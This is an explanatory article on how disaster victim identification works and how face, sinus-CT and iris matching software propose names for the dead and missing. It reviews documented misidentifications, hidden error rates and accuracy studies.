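# Confidence thresholds for AI systems that identify the dead and the missing

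## How the dead and missing are identified, and what a false match does

Disaster victim identification (DVI) is the procedure police and forensic specialists use to establish who died in an event with many victims, such as an air crash, an earthquake or a bombing. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, issued its first DVI guide in 1984, and the current edition is the *Disaster Victim Identification Guide* (2023). Investigators use much the same methods on single unidentified bodies, and some of the same records help to trace missing people who are still alive. Software that compares faces, teeth and medical scans can now propose names in both situations. The confidence needed in a proposed name depends on what officials and relatives then do with it.

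### The four stages

Identification starts with recovery, when teams treat the site as a crime scene. They photograph each body or body part where it lies, label it and give it a number. Under the scheme in INTERPOL's *Disaster Victim Identification Guide, Annexure 9* (2023), a code such as PM 44 0025 combines a country code with a serial number. It stays with the remains, the property found on them and every later sample, and is the body's only identity until someone establishes a name. Mistakes during recovery can affect all the later work. *Understanding the challenges of disaster victim identification* (Adamovic, Howes and colleagues, 2023) notes that after the 2002 bombing in Bali, volunteers did not always bag remains separately, which complicated everything that followed.

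In the post-mortem examination at the mortuary, specialists take photographs, fingerprints, medical images and DNA samples, chart the teeth, and clean and describe clothing and jewellery. They then file the post-mortem data and return the body to storage. The Dutch-led team that examined the dead of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014 ran five parallel lines of five stations each, with quality control as the last station.

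Other teams collect ante-mortem data, which are records made while a person was alive. They list the missing, interview relatives, and ask dentists, hospitals and police forces for any records they hold. They also take DNA from family members, or DNA and fingerprints from the missing person's home. Investigators can't control whether much of this material is available. In Thailand in 2004, for example, the tsunami that killed the victims also destroyed some of their dental records.

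Reconciliation is the formal comparison of the two sets of data. Specialists who find a sufficient match prepare a file for an identification board, over which a coroner or an equivalent official presides. If the board accepts the identification, the local authority issues a death certificate and releases the body to the family. If it does not, the case goes on hold, neither confirmed nor excluded, until more evidence arrives. (The 2023 guide adds a fifth phase, a review of the operation, but most accounts stop at four.)

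### What counts as evidence of identity

INTERPOL recognises fingerprints, dental comparison and DNA as primary identifiers. Any one of them can support an identification alone, and the serial number on a surgical implant sometimes can too. All other identifiers, including physical description, scars, tattoos, medical findings and clothing, are secondary and usually support a primary identifier.

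The line between primary and secondary identifiers is less firm than it looks. INTERPOL's short public summary of the process requires a "100% match" on at least one primary identifier, but its full guide allows secondary evidence to suffice in some contexts, case by case. *Re-examining so-called 'secondary identifiers' in Disaster Victim Identification (DVI)* (2023) questions the ranking, since an identifier's value depends on the circumstances. A healed wrist fracture does little to narrow down a city of a million people, but it may be enough to identify one of six passengers on a light aircraft if only that passenger had ever broken a wrist.

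None of the three primary identifiers (teeth, fingerprints and DNA) gives certainty. Forrest (2019), in *Forensic odontology in DVI*, points out that nobody has established whether every person's teeth or fingerprints are recognisably unique, and that DNA comparison rests on the probability of a random match. With all three, a coincidental match is very unlikely when the material is good, but good material is not always available. Where dental records are of high quality, dentists typically identify about 60% of victims and contribute to a further 30% of identifications. The poorer countries where disasters tend to kill the most people often have few such records.

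Recognition by relatives carries much less weight. INTERPOL accepts it only as an indication of identity, because injury and decomposition change a face and relatives looking at the dead are under extreme stress. *Forensic dental and medical response to the Bali bombing* (Lain, Griffiths and Hilton, 2003) puts the confirmed dead at 202. After the bombing, sixteen families said they had recognised a relative in a photograph or a body bag. Griffiths told Dental Community that dental records later showed half of them were wrong.

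Sixteen families is a small sample, and accuracy depends on the setting. *Application of the “bubbling” procedure to dead body portraits in forensic identification* also cites error rates of 50%, yet describes recognition before a routine autopsy as generally reliable. This is probably because a relative at a routine autopsy is confirming the identity of one person whom everyone already believes is dead, and the face is often intact. A family searching rows of disaster victims has many chances to pick the wrong face.

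Recognition is the most common method of identification, even if it is a weak one. *Role of forensic odontology in the identification of victims* reviewed 20 mass disasters and found that visual or personal identification accounted for 14,029 of 20,569 named victims (68%). Face-matching software relies on the face, as relatives do, and faces can change. INTERPOL advises against using photographs as the sole means of identification.

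### Closed lists, open lists and people who may be alive

In a closed disaster the victims belong to a known group, such as the people on a flight manifest. After a Jeju Air aircraft crashed in South Korea in December 2024, investigators took fingerprints from 151 of the 179 dead, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Air Disaster, 28 Victims' Fingerprints Unidentifiable*. Some of the other 28 were too badly injured, and others were children whose prints were not on any register, so police brought in machines that analyse DNA in about two hours. The Korea Times' *All 179 victims in the deadly Jeju Air crash identified* (2025) reports that authorities had named all of the dead within four days.

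In an open disaster, there is no list of the people involved. On 18 April 2015 a fishing boat sank between Libya and Italy with, by survivors' accounts, 800 to 1,000 migrants aboard. Italy raised the wreck, and forensic teams examined 528 complete or partial bodies. With the Red Cross's help, they gathered ante-mortem data on just over 300 missing people and family DNA for 200 of them. *Operation Melilli, forensic humanitarian medico legal activities* (Cattaneo, Mazzarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten years on, the teams had identified 33 victims and were confirming another 40. The lack of a manifest only partly explains this, since the sea had also mixed the remains together and the laboratories worked largely unpaid. The paper also reports that 65% of the migrant bodies recovered in Europe remain unidentified.

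Some events combine the two. The Air India crash of 2025 killed 241 people on the aircraft and 19 who were not passengers. According to Asia News Network's *Air India crash* (2025), 254 of them were identified by DNA and the other six by "facial recognition", which can mean either software or visual identification by a relative. Official lists can also be wrong about who is missing. The lists drawn up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Grenfell Tower fire in London left out undocumented migrants, according to Adamovic and colleagues.

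A complete closed list contains the right name, but an open list may not, so the correct result of searching it may be that none of the available names is right.

A person on an open list may also be alive. *Identifying terrorist attack victims* explains that after an attack some of the missing are unconscious in hospital or safe somewhere else. INTERPOL treats unconscious patients separately, because they have legal and medical rights that the rules for the dead do not cover. After floods in Nepal in 2026, two companies, the American firm NowtrKit and the Indian developer FaceTagr, offered to compare faces in photographs and videos with those of people declared missing (Macdonald, 2026, *Facetagr offers facial recognition to ID missing Nepal flood victims*).

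### Where software enters, and who decides

A forensic dentist can compare a body's teeth with a named person's dental records, but needs to know whose records to request. When a body arrives with no documents, witnesses or distinctive marks, its fingerprints, teeth and DNA may be in perfect condition and still have no known records to be compared with. Automated search is meant to find possible matches in such cases. *A Review on Automatic Personal Identification Using Panoramic Radiographs and Computed Tomography* describes methods that compare a scan of the unknown person with the image archives of hospitals and dental practices. In Australia, the forensic scientist Richard Bassed told Monash Lens' *Identity crisis* in 2023 that a team was testing commercial face recognition on photographs of the dead, from the freshly deceased to the badly decomposed.

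Having a probable name to start from seems to make a body much easier to identify. *A retrospective case review of decedents recovered from aquatic environments* covers 289 bodies found in water around Cape Town. Of the 96 that arrived at the mortuary without a probable identity, 24 remained unidentified, compared with only two of the other 193. Bodies that had been in the water longer were also more likely to arrive without a name, so the name does not explain the whole difference. The figures also don't show how many of the identifications were correct.

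For each search, a system returns a candidate list of the names it ranks as most similar. Its similarity score measures how alike two records are, but is not a probability. A likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable the evidence is if both records come from the same person than if they come from different people. The posterior probability is the chance that the name is right, given the comparison and everything known before it.

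None of these numbers is a legal identification. Under INTERPOL's procedure, the coroner or equivalent authority makes that decision. National arrangements vary. In Greece, the law gives the task to the police, and forensic practitioners supply evidence and typically learn the outcome afterwards, according to *An evaluation of forensic casework in Greece* (Mavroudas, Flouri and colleagues, 2026). Under pressure, officials can also bypass the formal procedure. *A dental perspective on the successes and limitations* records that after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, police identified many bodies on their own and handed them to families over the forensic team's objections.

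### False matches and missed matches

A false match links remains, or a found person, to the wrong identity. A missed match is a failure to link them to the right one when the records would allow it.

Suppose a board releases the body of A under the name of B. B's family receives a death certificate and a body, and holds a funeral. Legal matters that were waiting for an identification can go ahead; *Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications* mentions estates, probate and criminal investigations. B's name comes off the list of the missing, so nobody compares B's records with the unidentified bodies already in the mortuary or with those that arrive later, even though one of them may be B's. If B is alive in a hospital, the state has recorded a living person as dead, and the people most likely to look for B have stopped looking.

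A's family keeps searching. Even if they supplied excellent dental records and DNA, the body that would match is in another family's grave, and its file is closed. Forrest counts two injured parties for every wrong identification, the family that receives the wrong remains and the family whose relative is never returned. One false match can cause two missed matches, one for A and one for B.

Whether anyone notices the mistake depends partly on the list. On a closed list with every body recovered, B's body and A's name are left over at the end, and a DNA test will show that they do not belong together. An investigator who pairs them by elimination, without testing, makes a second false match and hides the first. With an open list, there are always other unidentified bodies and unmatched names, so the leftover body and name do not stand out.

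A match can be missed because of an error in a record or restricted access to patient names. Forrest reproduces a dental record in which the chart shows one tooth as extracted and the written notes show the one next to it. A dentist who trusted the wrong entry could exclude the right person. In Greece, investigators traced the surgical plate in an unidentified body to 20 possible patients at five foreign hospitals. They needed a court order to learn the patients' names, and twelve years later the case was still unresolved. A family has probably spent those years without an answer. The body, the plate and the DNA samples still exist, and a court order could still lead to an identification.

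### What can be undone

Legal records are the easiest part of a false match to correct. A court or registrar can cancel a death certificate, although money already inherited may be hard to recover. A burial can be reversed if someone recorded where the body lies. After Operation Melilli, the 528 bodies were buried in documented graves in 11 Italian cities, and bone samples were kept for DNA, so a relative who comes forward years from now can still find the right one. If a body is exhumed, one family gives up a grave it has tended and another holds a funeral long after the death, but both can end up with the right person. Without burial records, a mistake can't be reversed this way. After the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, news reports described mass graves in which many of the dead had no formal identification.

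Cremation cannot be reversed, and Griffiths asked how anyone would have identified the eight bodies mistakenly recognized in Bali if the team had released them and the families had cremated them. If a laboratory has kept bone or a DNA profile, it can still work out whose body it was, and that person's family can at least stop searching, though there is nothing left to bury. Without a sample, identification is unlikely. *Genetic Identification of Burned Human Remains* collects cases in which laboratories identified severely burned victims of fires and crashes, but those successes are no reason to expect a usable profile from cremated ash. Forrest says that after the 2004 tsunami, nobody could verify the hurried visual identifications once the bodies had been cremated or buried, and that the early releases undermined later scientific work.

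Correcting a death certificate after a false match also cannot give families back the years that one spent mourning at a stranger's grave or another spent searching for someone already buried. A missed match takes years as well, and a parent may die before the answer comes. Even a correct identification can do lasting harm if relatives had to make it by looking at the body. *Identifying terrorist attack victims*, which notes mistaken recognitions after the Paris attacks of November 2015, describes how a parent may later wonder, "Was the child I recognized a year ago my own?"

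## Documented misidentifications of the dead

A body can get the wrong name in several ways. An examiner or a program may wrongly conclude that two records come from the same person. Someone at a crash scene may put a handbag beside the wrong woman, so that she gets its owner's name without any comparison of records. A coffin can carry the right name and still contain parts of other people. Officials in a hurry sometimes name bodies they haven't identified. Requiring more confidence in a match would prevent some false matches, but it would do little about mixed remains, swapped labels or haste. Of the deaths described here, only the first involved face recognition software.

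### Ludhiana, 2026

On Sunday 13 September 2026, police in Ludhiana, Punjab, India, shot dead two men on a motorcycle. Police said the men had refused to stop and then fired at officers. The city's police commissioner named both men the same day. IANS's *Two gangsters shot dead in Punjab; shooting bid averted* (2026) gave their names as Karanjot Singh and Sandeep Singh, both of Amritsar, and reported that Sandeep Singh was facing one criminal case.

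Police misidentified the second dead man, Gurpreet Singh, aged 18. *Police Facial Recognition System Named a Living Man Dead* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, explains the error based on a report in The Tribune, a Chandigarh newspaper. Officers had uploaded photographs of both dead men to the Punjab Artificial Intelligence System (PAIS), which compares a face with those in a database. It matched the first man correctly but matched Gurpreet Singh to Sandeep, who had a criminal record, and the police announced Sandeep's name.

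The identification relied on the face alone, and the error came to light because Sandeep was alive. Police had probably taken his fingerprints when they charged him, and could have compared them with the dead man's. He was also out on bail, so officers could have looked for him.

CaraComp attributes the mistake to a strong resemblance between the two men. That is plausible, though a vendor has an interest in explanations that don't fault the technology. Gurpreet Singh may also have been absent from the database, in which case the system should have returned no match.

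The correction took at most five days, but by then the police had publicly attached a living man's criminal case to a dead teenager. The commissioner had presented the records of both dead men alongside his account of the shooting.

In July 1994, without using any software, Punjab police wrongly identified a man they had shot dead in Ropar district as the militant Gurnam Singh Bandala. The Tribune reports that police in another district arrested Bandala in October 1998. Again the misidentification surfaced because the named man was alive, but this time it took four years. The dead man was allegedly Sukhpal Singh. More than 29 years after the death, according to The Tribune, police added charges of murder and disappearance of evidence to the case, so the wrong name may have been deliberate.

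### The Yak-42 crash, 2003

On 26 May 2003, a chartered Yakovlev-42 airliner crashed near Trabzon in Turkey, killing all 75 people on board, including 62 Spanish soldiers returning from Afghanistan. Conditions for identifying the bodies were good for a disaster, because investigators had a closed list of victims and Turkish rescuers had placed the bodies in separate, numbered bags. *YAK-42* (Jiménez Fernández, 2017), a medical thesis that draws on the court judgments, describes the misidentifications that followed.

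Spanish military doctors examined the bodies with a Turkish forensic team that afternoon and the following day. They used uniforms, weapons, identity tags, identity cards and personal belongings to name 32 of the soldiers with reasonable certainty. The doctors could not identify the other 30 by looking at them, and the Turkish team warned the Spanish officials that identifying them would require DNA.

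General Vicente Navarro, who was in charge of the identification, nevertheless drew up a list with a name beside each of the 62 body numbers. He had assigned 30 of the names at random. But the document that he and another general signed at the handover, in the early hours of 28 May, listed only 32 numbers with names and, in a separate paragraph, 30 numbers without any. Thirty bodies should therefore have been put on hold, but Navarro told the other general that he had identified them all.

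The coffins flew to Spain within hours. The two doctors then received orders to write autopsy reports, which they based on their notes from Turkey. At Navarro's suggestion, they left out details that might have raised doubts about the identifications, on the pretext of softening descriptions of the injuries. There was a state funeral that afternoon, and each family received a coffin. The Los Angeles Times' *World Briefing / Spain* reports that prosecutors argued the team had rushed because the Spanish government wanted the bodies home quickly for the ceremony.

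The team omitted the obvious check, DNA testing, as well as much simpler ones. Jiménez Fernández concludes that the team either failed to collect ante-mortem data properly or did not use it, and gives the example of two bodies with wedding rings, each engraved with the wedding date. The soldiers' families could have supplied those dates by telephone.

Nobody made any comparison to identify the 30 soldiers. Assigning 30 names to 30 bodies at random would give one correct match on average, but here there were none. The closed list did not expose the errors either, because Navarro had assigned each name to exactly one body, with no names or bodies left over.

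Lee (2004), in *Spain*, reports that Turkish authorities released DNA results showing that 22 of 39 retested bodies had gone to the wrong families, and that the Spanish government replaced three of its top generals. The other 17 identifications were correct, according to Expatica. After relatives brought a criminal complaint, a Spanish court had the national forensic institute test the identifications, and the number of known errors rose to 30.

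In November 2004 the authorities exhumed the misidentified bodies and gave them to the right families. They could not do this for two victims, whose ashes had already been scattered. In 2009 a court sentenced Navarro to three years in prison for falsifying documents and the two doctors to 18 months each as accomplices. It also awarded €10,000 to the heirs of each of the 30 soldiers. The Ministerio de Defensa's *Comparecencia de la Ministra de Defensa, María Dolores de Cospedal* (2017), a statement to parliament, records that the convicted men paid the compensation.

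Even then, the recovery was incomplete. La Moncloa's *Turkey is to hand over to Spain human remains* (2019) reports that Turkish judicial authorities exhumed more remains at the crash site in December 2019, and that others taken for DNA analysis after the crash were still in an institution in Istanbul.

### Patio 29

Patio 29 is a section of the General Cemetery in Santiago, Chile, where the military regime buried victims of the 1973 coup in graves marked only "N.N.", for no name. Investigators exhumed more than 120 bodies there in 1991. Over the following years, Chile's state forensic service assigned names to 96 of the bodies and returned them to families.

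Its specialists mainly compared skeletons with relatives' accounts and records of a missing person's height, age, injuries and teeth. They also laid photographs of faces over images of skulls to see whether the features lined up. These comparisons can rule people out fairly well but are much weaker at identifying one person, because several young men of similar build may fit the same skeleton. Chile also had many more disappeared people than there were bodies in Patio 29, so the specialists could find a good fit for a skeleton even when they didn't have the right person's records.

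The specialists identified the remains without reliable DNA comparison with relatives. This was partly excusable at first, because the technique was new when the work began and old bone is difficult to test. But outside experts raised doubts during the 1990s, and the service did not withdraw the names. In 2006, after DNA tests, it acknowledged that 48 of the 96 identifications were wrong and another 37 were doubtful, leaving 11 in neither group.

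Because the families had buried the bones, laboratories could test them again. Officials asked relatives for new blood samples and for the return of the remains, which some had tended for a decade. Some families later received the right person's remains, but others gave up a grave and received no remains in return.

Of these cases, Patio 29 most closely resembles how face-matching software identifies the dead. Trained people compared the shape of a head with a photograph and mistook a good fit among many candidates for an identification, a mistake Ludhiana police also made in a single day.

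### Whitney Cerak and Laura Van Ryn, 2006

On 26 April 2006 a lorry crossed the central reservation of a motorway in Indiana and hit a van from Taylor University, killing five people. Laura Van Ryn, a student in the van, died, and another student, Whitney Cerak, went to hospital in a coma. Officials misidentified Cerak as Van Ryn because of belongings at the scene and because both women were blonde and of similar build.

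Nobody compared dental records or fingerprints. Cerak's family held a closed-coffin funeral for her without viewing the body. Van Ryn's family sat beside the survivor for about five weeks. Her face was swollen and bandaged, and they had no reason to doubt what officials had told them. As she recovered, she said things that made no sense to them, and when someone asked her to write her name, she wrote "Whitney". Dental records then confirmed that she was Whitney Cerak.

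This was a labelling error. A woman was given the wrong name at the roadside, it stayed with her in the ambulance and the hospital, and everyone who dealt with her afterwards started from it. Similar errors can happen in a mass disaster. *Identifying terrorist attack victims* notes that personal effects get mixed up even when the bodies are in good condition. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, bodies reached one mortuary already labelled with presumed names based on circumstantial evidence. *A dental perspective on the successes and limitations* suggests that these labels may have influenced the specialists who examined the bodies.

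The Ceraks got their daughter back alive, while the Van Ryns learned that theirs had been dead for five weeks and that the Ceraks had already held a funeral for her. Cemetery workers exhumed Van Ryn's body so that her family could bury her.

A threshold on dental or fingerprint comparisons would not have helped, because officials never made one. Software could make this kind of error harder to spot. If an operator searches with a photograph filed under the wrong body number, a correct match will assign the name to the wrong body.

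### Air India, 2025

After the Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June 2025, authorities made nearly all the identifications by DNA and sent the remains of some of the British victims home. In July a lawyer for several families, James Healy-Pratt, said that at least two of the coffins had been wrong. One contained remains from more than one person, which had to be separated before the funeral. The other did not contain the family's relative, and they cancelled the burial.

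India's foreign ministry answered that the authorities had handled all the remains professionally and with respect for the dead. The two positions may be compatible, because a DNA match between a tissue fragment and a passenger identifies only that fragment. The crash and fire had broken up and mixed the bodies. If mortuary staff then put another person's fragments in the same bag, the coffin would contain someone else's remains even though the DNA result was correct. For the coffin that held someone else entirely, a swapped label or bag is at least as likely as a faulty DNA comparison.

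After identification, somebody should have confirmed that everything in each coffin belonged to the person named on it, but nobody did. Fiona Wilcox, a London coroner, found the errors because she tested the remains against DNA from the families when the coffins arrived. Staff could separate the mixed remains, but the family whose coffin held a stranger had nobody to bury, and their relative's remains might have been anywhere, including in another family's grave. Some families had already buried or cremated their dead in India, where no second coroner opened the coffins.

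### Why the true error rate is unknown

Sandeep Singh, Gurnam Singh Bandala and Whitney Cerak were mistakenly identified as dead, and the errors came to light because they were alive. The other misidentifications of the dead came to light when somebody tested the remains again, because relatives sued, doubts had built up over years or a body crossed a border into another coroner's jurisdiction. The FBI's false fingerprint match of the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield to the 2004 Madrid bombings came to light when Spanish police linked the print to another man.

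Most identifications are never followed by an event that would expose an error, such as a DNA test or the supposedly dead person turning up alive. If officials confuse two people who are both dead, neither can turn up alive, and a family that has received a body with an official certificate rarely asks for a DNA test. If a fraction *e* of identifications are wrong and a fraction *d* of those errors come to light, the known error rate is *e* × *d*, which is lower than the true rate *e* unless every error surfaces. Nobody can work out *d* from the known cases alone, because the calculation also requires the number of errors that stayed hidden.

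The number of known errors in the Yak-42 identifications rose with further testing, from none at the funeral to 22 after the first DNA results and 30 after the full set, although the bodies in the graves had not changed. Retested cases don't give a general error rate either, because Spain and Chile retested when people already suspected something. About half of the retested identifications proved wrong in each country (30 of 62 and at least 48 of 96), but that is weak evidence about identifications that nobody had reason to question. Estimating the general rate would require retesting identifications picked at random.

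A recent case involving living people shows how far a count of known errors can fall short. In July 2026, Delhi police used face recognition cameras at a student protest at Jantar Mantar, in central Delhi. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that the police told India's Supreme Court the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records there between 20 and 26 July. A petition against the surveillance claims that the police had earlier described the technology as a tool for tracing missing persons and identifying the dead, according to The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage* (2026).

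The Indian Express then checked some of the names against custody records. Mehra (2026) summarises the results in a Hindi-language report for the news site Patrika. The newspaper focused on 205 people whose records listed the gravest charges: murder, attempted murder, rape and sexual offences against children. At least 25 of them were in jail when the system identified them as being at the protest. The system had flagged 21 of the 25 on 25 July.

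The newspaper examined only 205 of the 2,873 names, so the 25 false matches it found don't imply an error rate of 0.9%. They make up 12% of the names examined, but even there the check could catch a false match only if the person named was a prisoner. If a camera mistook a student for a murder suspect who was at home on bail, the custody records would not reveal the mistake.

The size of the gap depends on how many false matches fell on prisoners. If half of them did, the 25 known errors imply about 50 false matches among the 205. If only a quarter did, they imply about 100, or nearly half the list. Neither fraction is known; the point is how much the answer moves. (An out-of-date custody record could also place a free man in jail, so even the 25 needs some care.)

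The 12% is also not a reliable estimate for the remaining 2,668. People accused of murder are more likely to be in jail than people accused of minor offences, so the same check would expose fewer errors in minor cases even if the system were wrong just as often. All these figures cover only the people the system flagged, so they don't show how many faces the cameras scanned or how many people with records walked past unrecognised.

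The police say they will verify each person in the field before acting on a match. This check matters because Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court allowed the government to proceed against the 2,873. Earlier police practice raises some concern about how much weight officers give a match. Deccan Herald reported on records, obtained by a digital rights group, showing that Delhi police treated a match above 80% as positive, though the police also described further investigation before legal action.

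The Delhi check was possible because prison staff know where their prisoners are. No equivalent check exists for a system that searches a list of missing people. If police wrongly identify a body as someone in a criminal database, that person is usually alive and may have an address, a lawyer and a court date, so somebody is likely to notice. The error is harder to notice when the name comes from a list of the missing, because nobody can find that person, and their continued absence is what everyone would expect if the identification were right.

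## How AI systems propose a name, and how often they are right

A wrong name can go unnoticed for years, so casework provides little evidence of a system's accuracy. Researchers instead test the system on bodies whose identity they already know. They search for each person as though the name were unknown and count how often the system finds the right one. The success rate depends heavily on the state of the body and on whether the test includes people who are not in the records.

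### From an image to a list of names

Systems that compare faces, irises or medical scans follow much the same steps. A technician takes an image of the body, and software checks whether the image is usable, for example by trying to detect a face. If it is, the software converts the image into a template, a set of numbers describing the features it compares. It then compares this template with those in a gallery, the stored records of known people, such as passport photographs or a hospital's scans. The software gives each record a similarity score, ranks the records by score and returns the top ones as a candidate list, sometimes leaving out any below a minimum score.

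Heinrich, Hubig and colleagues (2025), in *Automated identification of unknown decedents*, describe a method for CT scans (X-ray images of the body in slices) in which each step is easy to follow. It uses the maxillary sinuses, air-filled cavities in the cheekbones whose shape differs from person to person. The program sharpens the edges in a slice, finds points where the brightness changes abruptly, and stores a numerical description of the area around each one. For every point in the dead person's image it looks for the most similar point in the gallery image, and keeps the pair only if the second-best candidate is much less similar. It then discards pairs that do not fit the same overall alignment of the two images. The score is the share of points that found a partner, averaged over a comparison in each direction:

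score = (*m*<sub>AB</sub> + *m*<sub>BA</sub>) / (2 × *n*<sub>A</sub>) × 100%

Here A is the dead person's image, B is the gallery image, *m* is the number of matched points in each direction, and *n*<sub>A</sub> is the number of points in A. Two copies of the same image score 100%.

This program follows fixed rules and does not learn from examples, so it is not AI in the usual sense. Modern face recognition uses neural networks trained on many photographs, and the individual numbers in their templates have no obvious meaning. An examiner can judge whether the matched points in a sinus scan make sense, which is harder with a face template.

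A system can fail at the quality check or at the comparison. If the software can't make a template, it returns no list, and the operator knows the search failed. A failed comparison is harder to spot, because a list of wrong names looks like a list with the right name on it.

### What death does to the image

Face recognition works best when a living person looks straight at the camera. The dead often have closed eyes and an open mouth, and their heads lie at an angle. Michalski, Malec and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Facial recognition for disaster victim identification* that the software they tested tended to fail on photographs with these features. In some of their pictures, breathing equipment also covered part of the face.

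Even a fresh body can look different from photographs of the person alive. *Post-mortem to ante-mortem facial image comparison for deceased migrant identification* (Wilkinson, Pizzolato and colleagues, 2024) reports comparisons made by eye in which the eyes and skin colour could not be used in most cases. The tip of the nose often pointed further down than it had in life, possibly because a body bag had pressed on it. Later, the sides of the face and the area around the eyes swell, while the upper lip and the middle of the face shrink. Moles, scars, ears and teeth are more useful, though moles and scars can disappear as the skin decomposes.

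After death, the cornea (the clear layer in front of the iris) clouds over and wrinkles, but the bone around the sinuses changes much less. Heinrich and colleagues attribute most of the drop in their scores to how the bodies were scanned and to injuries. Hospital staff position a patient's head in a standard way, but a body usually lies on the scanner table with its head unsupported, and a slight tilt can fill half a slice with different structures. A whole-body scan also shows the head in less detail, because the head takes up only a small part of the image. A mortuary can correct some of these problems by repositioning the head or taking another picture, but it can't do much about burns or advanced decomposition.

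### Faces

Michalski and colleagues ran what they believe was the largest test of face recognition on the dead. They used mortuary photographs from the Victorian Institute of Forensic Medicine and a commercial algorithm from Cognitec. Their gallery held several million portraits, to imitate the databases that passport and driving licence agencies keep.

The software could not produce a template from 76% of the mortuary images that showed a face. Many of these were ordinary case photographs taken from awkward angles. The failure rate was only 11% for front-on portraits, so a mortuary could avoid many failures by photographing each face from the front. The failure rate for portraits also varied with the cause of death: 3% for people who had died by hanging, 10% for those who had drowned, 19% for those with trauma and 39% for those with burns.

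The team then searched the gallery with 7,960 images that had produced a template and showed a person in the gallery. For portraits, the right person appeared among the first 20 results in 71% of searches. This figure excludes images that produced no template. If the 11% failure rate also applied to portraits of people in the gallery, the success rate for all such portraits would be about 63% (0.89 × 0.71). Results were best for people who had died by hanging and worst for people with burns, although only 12 portraits of burned people could be used for matching.

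Newer algorithms may do better, but progress on living faces does not guarantee the same progress on dead ones. Michalski and colleagues cite an earlier test on 330 images of people who had drowned crossing the Mediterranean. The best algorithm had an equal error rate of 13.21%, meaning that at a certain minimum score for a match, it wrongly accepted 13.21% of pairs of different people and wrongly rejected the same share of pairs of the same person.

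### When the right person is not in the gallery

The 71% is a rank-based success rate, meaning how often the right person appears near the top of the list when that person is in the gallery. It doesn't measure performance in searches where the person is absent, which are common after an open disaster or when police find a single unknown body.

Without a minimum score, a system always returns the most similar people in its database, even when the right person isn't there. Its top-rank success rate counts only searches where the right person is present, so the rate could be 100% even if the system proposed a stranger in every other search. An investigator with an unidentified body can't tell in advance whether the person is in the database.

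The measure that covers these cases is the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

FPIR = searches for absent people that return at least one candidate / all searches for absent people

A candidate counts only if its score reaches the minimum. Raising the minimum lowers the false positive identification rate (FPIR) but also removes some of the right names, so the FPIR means little without the success rate at the same minimum.

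Michalski and colleagues measured both by running each search twice, the second time after removing the dead person's own photographs from the gallery, so that any name returned was wrong. In one example, they set the minimum score so that 40% of the second searches still returned someone. At that setting, portraits of people who were in the gallery brought up the right person among the first 100 images 53% of the time, and in first place 46%. The 53% is lower than the earlier 71%, even though the list is longer, because the minimum score excludes some right answers.

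Suppose a mortuary searches for 100 people at this setting, and half of them are in the gallery. The system would rank the right person first for about 23 of the 50 who are in the gallery. For about 20 of the 50 who are not, it would return a list containing only wrong names. The operator would see at least 43 lists, with nothing on them to show which of these two groups each belongs to.

Injuries lowered the scores between a dead person and their own photographs but hardly changed the scores with strangers. The study concludes that searching with a badly damaged face does not increase the risk of misidentification. That is true for each search, but if searches return fewer correct names and as many wrong ones as before, a larger share of the names will be wrong. A name proposed for a burned face therefore deserves more suspicion than one proposed for an intact face, even if both searches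 used the same minimum score.

### Sinus scans

Heinrich and colleagues tested their method at Jena University Hospital in Germany on ten dead people who had been given a "virtual autopsy" by CT. The gallery contained 60,255 slices from 853 scans of 738 people, taken while they were alive. The program compared up to 25 slices of each body with the whole gallery and ranked the 738 people mainly by how often each was the top match. The right person ranked first for five of the ten bodies, in the top two for eight, and in the top seven for all ten.

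This is a good result for a program that chose among 738 people without using information about age or sex. But with only ten searches, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The ranking also depended on how the team combined the slices. When they ranked people by their single highest score instead, the right person still came first in half the searches, but only tenth in two others.

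The scores separated right matches from wrong ones much less clearly than in living patients. In an earlier study that compared only scans made in life, two scans of the same person scored 6.96% on average, and scans of different people scored 0.64%. When one of the scans came from a body, the same-person average fell to 1.76%, while the different-person average barely changed, at 0.67%. The same-person average was therefore less than three times the different-person average, compared with about eleven times in the earlier study.

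The averages also don't show how much the scores overlapped. In one search, a stranger scored 2.60%, which was higher than the right person's score in nine of the ten searches. A minimum score that excluded that stranger would also have excluded those nine correct matches. The ranking was still useful because it compared scores only within each search. Raw scores can't be compared between bodies, which is one reason to convert them into likelihood ratios.

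All ten people were in the gallery because the team selected bodies that had an earlier head scan on file. Heinrich and colleagues attribute any failure to find a person who is absent from the gallery to the data rather than the method, but the program would still rank somebody else first. They describe the method as a way to find reference scans for a qualified examiner, and do not propose treating the first name as an identification. In their test, the examiner would have had to look at no more than seven people for each body.

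A larger study used the frontal sinuses, which lie above the eyes. *Forensic personal identification using two-dimensional computed tomographic imaging of the frontal sinus* covers 180 dead people and compares scans in pairs, with no ranked search. The better of its two programs accepted 95% of the pairs from the same person and 12.9% of the pairs from different people. That may be adequate for checking one suspected name, but at the same rate a search through Jena's 738 patients would wrongly accept about 95 people.

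### Irises

Iris recognition can work after death, although researchers long thought it would not. The first successful matches, made a few days after death, date from 2016. In *Beyond Mortality*, Bhuyian, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) published eye images of 259 dead people from a medical examiner's office in Dutchess County, New York. A technician took them with a handheld near-infrared camera and an ordinary tablet camera, in sessions about twelve hours apart. The last images of one person were taken almost 70 days after death.

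The team combined these pictures with older collections to reach 338 people, and tested five matching programs. The best one had equal error rates of 10% for men and 12% for women, compared with 36% for the worst. It was also the only one with a component trained on images of dead people's eyes to find the usable part of the iris. Two of the others could not process more than a quarter of the pairs in some groups. Near-infrared images worked much better than ordinary photographs, and comparing one type with the other worked worst, which is a problem if the only record of a missing person's eyes is an ordinary photograph.

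Accuracy fell with time, mostly within the first 72 hours. All five programs became clearly worse at telling whether two images showed the same eye when the team added images from the second and third days. Adding later images, up to the tenth day, made less difference. But each later group also contained all the earlier images, so the results for the whole ten days are probably better than they would be for a body found on the ninth day.

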